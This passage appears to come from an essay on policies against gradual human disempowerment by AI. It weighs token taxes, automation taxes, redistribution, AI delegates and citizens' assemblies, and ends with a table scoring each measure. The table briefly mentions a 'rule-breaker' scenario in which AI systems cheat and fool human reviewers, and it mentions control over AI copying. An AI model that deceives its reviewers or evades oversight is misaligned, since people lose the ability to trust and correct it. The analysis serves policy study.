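Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If *ε* is 0.5, for illustration, the maximum is 46% of GDP when labour earns 60% of income and less than 10% of GDP when labour earns 10%.

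Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale, for example 10% of the price of the tokens. The cloud company running the model would count the tokens and check the AI company's figures from outside. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on typical use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, so a country that rents its AI from abroad would still get some revenue.

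The tax would apply only to final consumption. A person chatting with an assistant would pay it, but a company using AI to serve another company would not. Irwin and colleagues exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment, which is why economists often exempt business inputs. But they also present the tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the advantage that tax law gives machines over workers. Hammer Co. would pay nothing extra when it replaced its purchasing manager with AI. The tax could raise money, but it would hardly change the obedient run or the monopolist run.

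Taxing business use at the same rate wouldn't help much either. If AI does a $100 task for $30, a 10% tax raises its cost only to $33. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the tax needed to offset the effect of competition is much higher. Each of the model's ten firms bears only $3.50 of the $35 in spending that the market loses when AI takes over a task. A tax of $31.50 per automated task, which is more than the AI itself costs, would make each firm bear the whole loss. The firms would then automate no more than a monopolist would, but a monopolist would still automate.

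Openly downloadable models are a problem for a token tax too, because a firm that runs one on its own computers buys no tokens to tax. Irwin and colleagues list this as a question for research. Until someone answers it, a high tax would push users towards the models that are hardest to control.

### When help makes people more dependent

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using progressive taxes on AI revenue to support people and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The money could prevent absolute disempowerment, which would be a major achievement, but it would not necessarily restore people's leverage. For example, a strike by subsidised clerks would cause little disruption if AI could do their jobs for less.

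*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a problem it calls a shifted burden. If the economy stops serving people and the state steps in to support them, people depend more on the state just as it is losing its own reasons to serve them. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 in tax. If she emigrates, the government loses $10,000 a year. If AI takes her job and the state pays her $40,000 a year, the government would instead save $40,000 a year if she left. She may live almost as well as before, but she now depends on the government for her income, and it no longer has a financial reason to want her to stay.

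Irwin and colleagues recognise the danger of a state that doesn't need its people's work, but they overstate it when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. They want governments to pass a token tax while those governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens. The timing is sensible, but a government funded by token taxes could lose that incentive anyway. Taxing consumers gives a government some reason to want people to have money to spend, but not if most of that money comes from the government.

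Legal rights to a share of the income from AI might be safer than benefits that politicians set each year. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, so such an arrangement can last for decades. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment. Alaska also still needs its residents for other things, so a similar dividend might be less secure under a government that didn't need its people.

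The burden can also shift in other directions. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they can say and read. Giving citizens more direct control over the state also gives more control over it to anyone who can manipulate public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve people better in the long run.

### AI delegates and citizens' assemblies

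Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates, which would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with other AI systems. If a government published a 900-page bill on a Friday, a citizen's delegate could read it that evening, find the clause that cut her pension and join thousands of other delegates in proposing an amendment by Monday, which only well-funded lobbyists can do at present.

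AI delegates would make people better informed and better organised, which could help a lot while governments still need public support. But they give a government no new reason to listen. If a strike wouldn't hurt anyone and the police are automated, the government can ignore even a perfectly drafted objection. Using a delegate also means handing over more decisions. Someone whose delegate negotiates on 200 issues a year may soon stop forming opinions about most of them, and she will rely on the company that supplies the delegate.

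For culture, Sahoo proposes permanent assemblies of citizens, chosen by lot, to set binding rules for AI companions, recommendation systems and similar products. Because the assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, new kinds of product would need permission before release. An index would track how much popular culture people still create, select and take part in, and a sharp fall in any part of the index would trigger a review. Sahoo recognises that strict countries would be at a disadvantage and proposes an international body to coordinate them. The assemblies would give people real decisions to make, but, like a legal floor, they depend on a state willing to enforce their rules.

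| Measure | Obedient run | Rule-breaker run | Monopolist run | Human leverage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal floor on human decisions | Stops at the floor | Helps only if reviewers catch cheating | Stops at the floor | Preserves some if people exercise judgment | Argument; evidence that reviewers often follow wrong advice |
| Operator alignment | No help; may speed delegation | Helps if the operator doesn't want cheating | No help; may speed delegation | Better tools for coordination | Argument; experiments with contracts in simple games |
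| Control over copying | No effect | Helps, except with models outside the system | No effect | May concentrate power | Argument, partly from biology |
| Automated selection criteria | No effect | Removes the reward for fooling judges | No effect | Reduces it if people stop judging AI | Proof within a model; an experiment showing side effects |
| Token tax on consumers | Almost no effect | No effect | Almost no effect | Revenue for the state, little leverage for people | Argument |
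| Large tax on automated tasks | Slows it | No effect | May slow it a little | Preserves some jobs | Economic model |
| Redistribution | No effect | No effect | No effect | Income, but more dependence on the state | Argument; mixed evidence from oil states |
| AI delegates | May slow it through politics | Little effect | May slow it through politics | A stronger voice while governments still need people | Argument |
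| Citizens' assemblies | Could set limits in culture | Could ban manipulative products | Could set limits in culture | Decisions, if the state enforces them | Argument |
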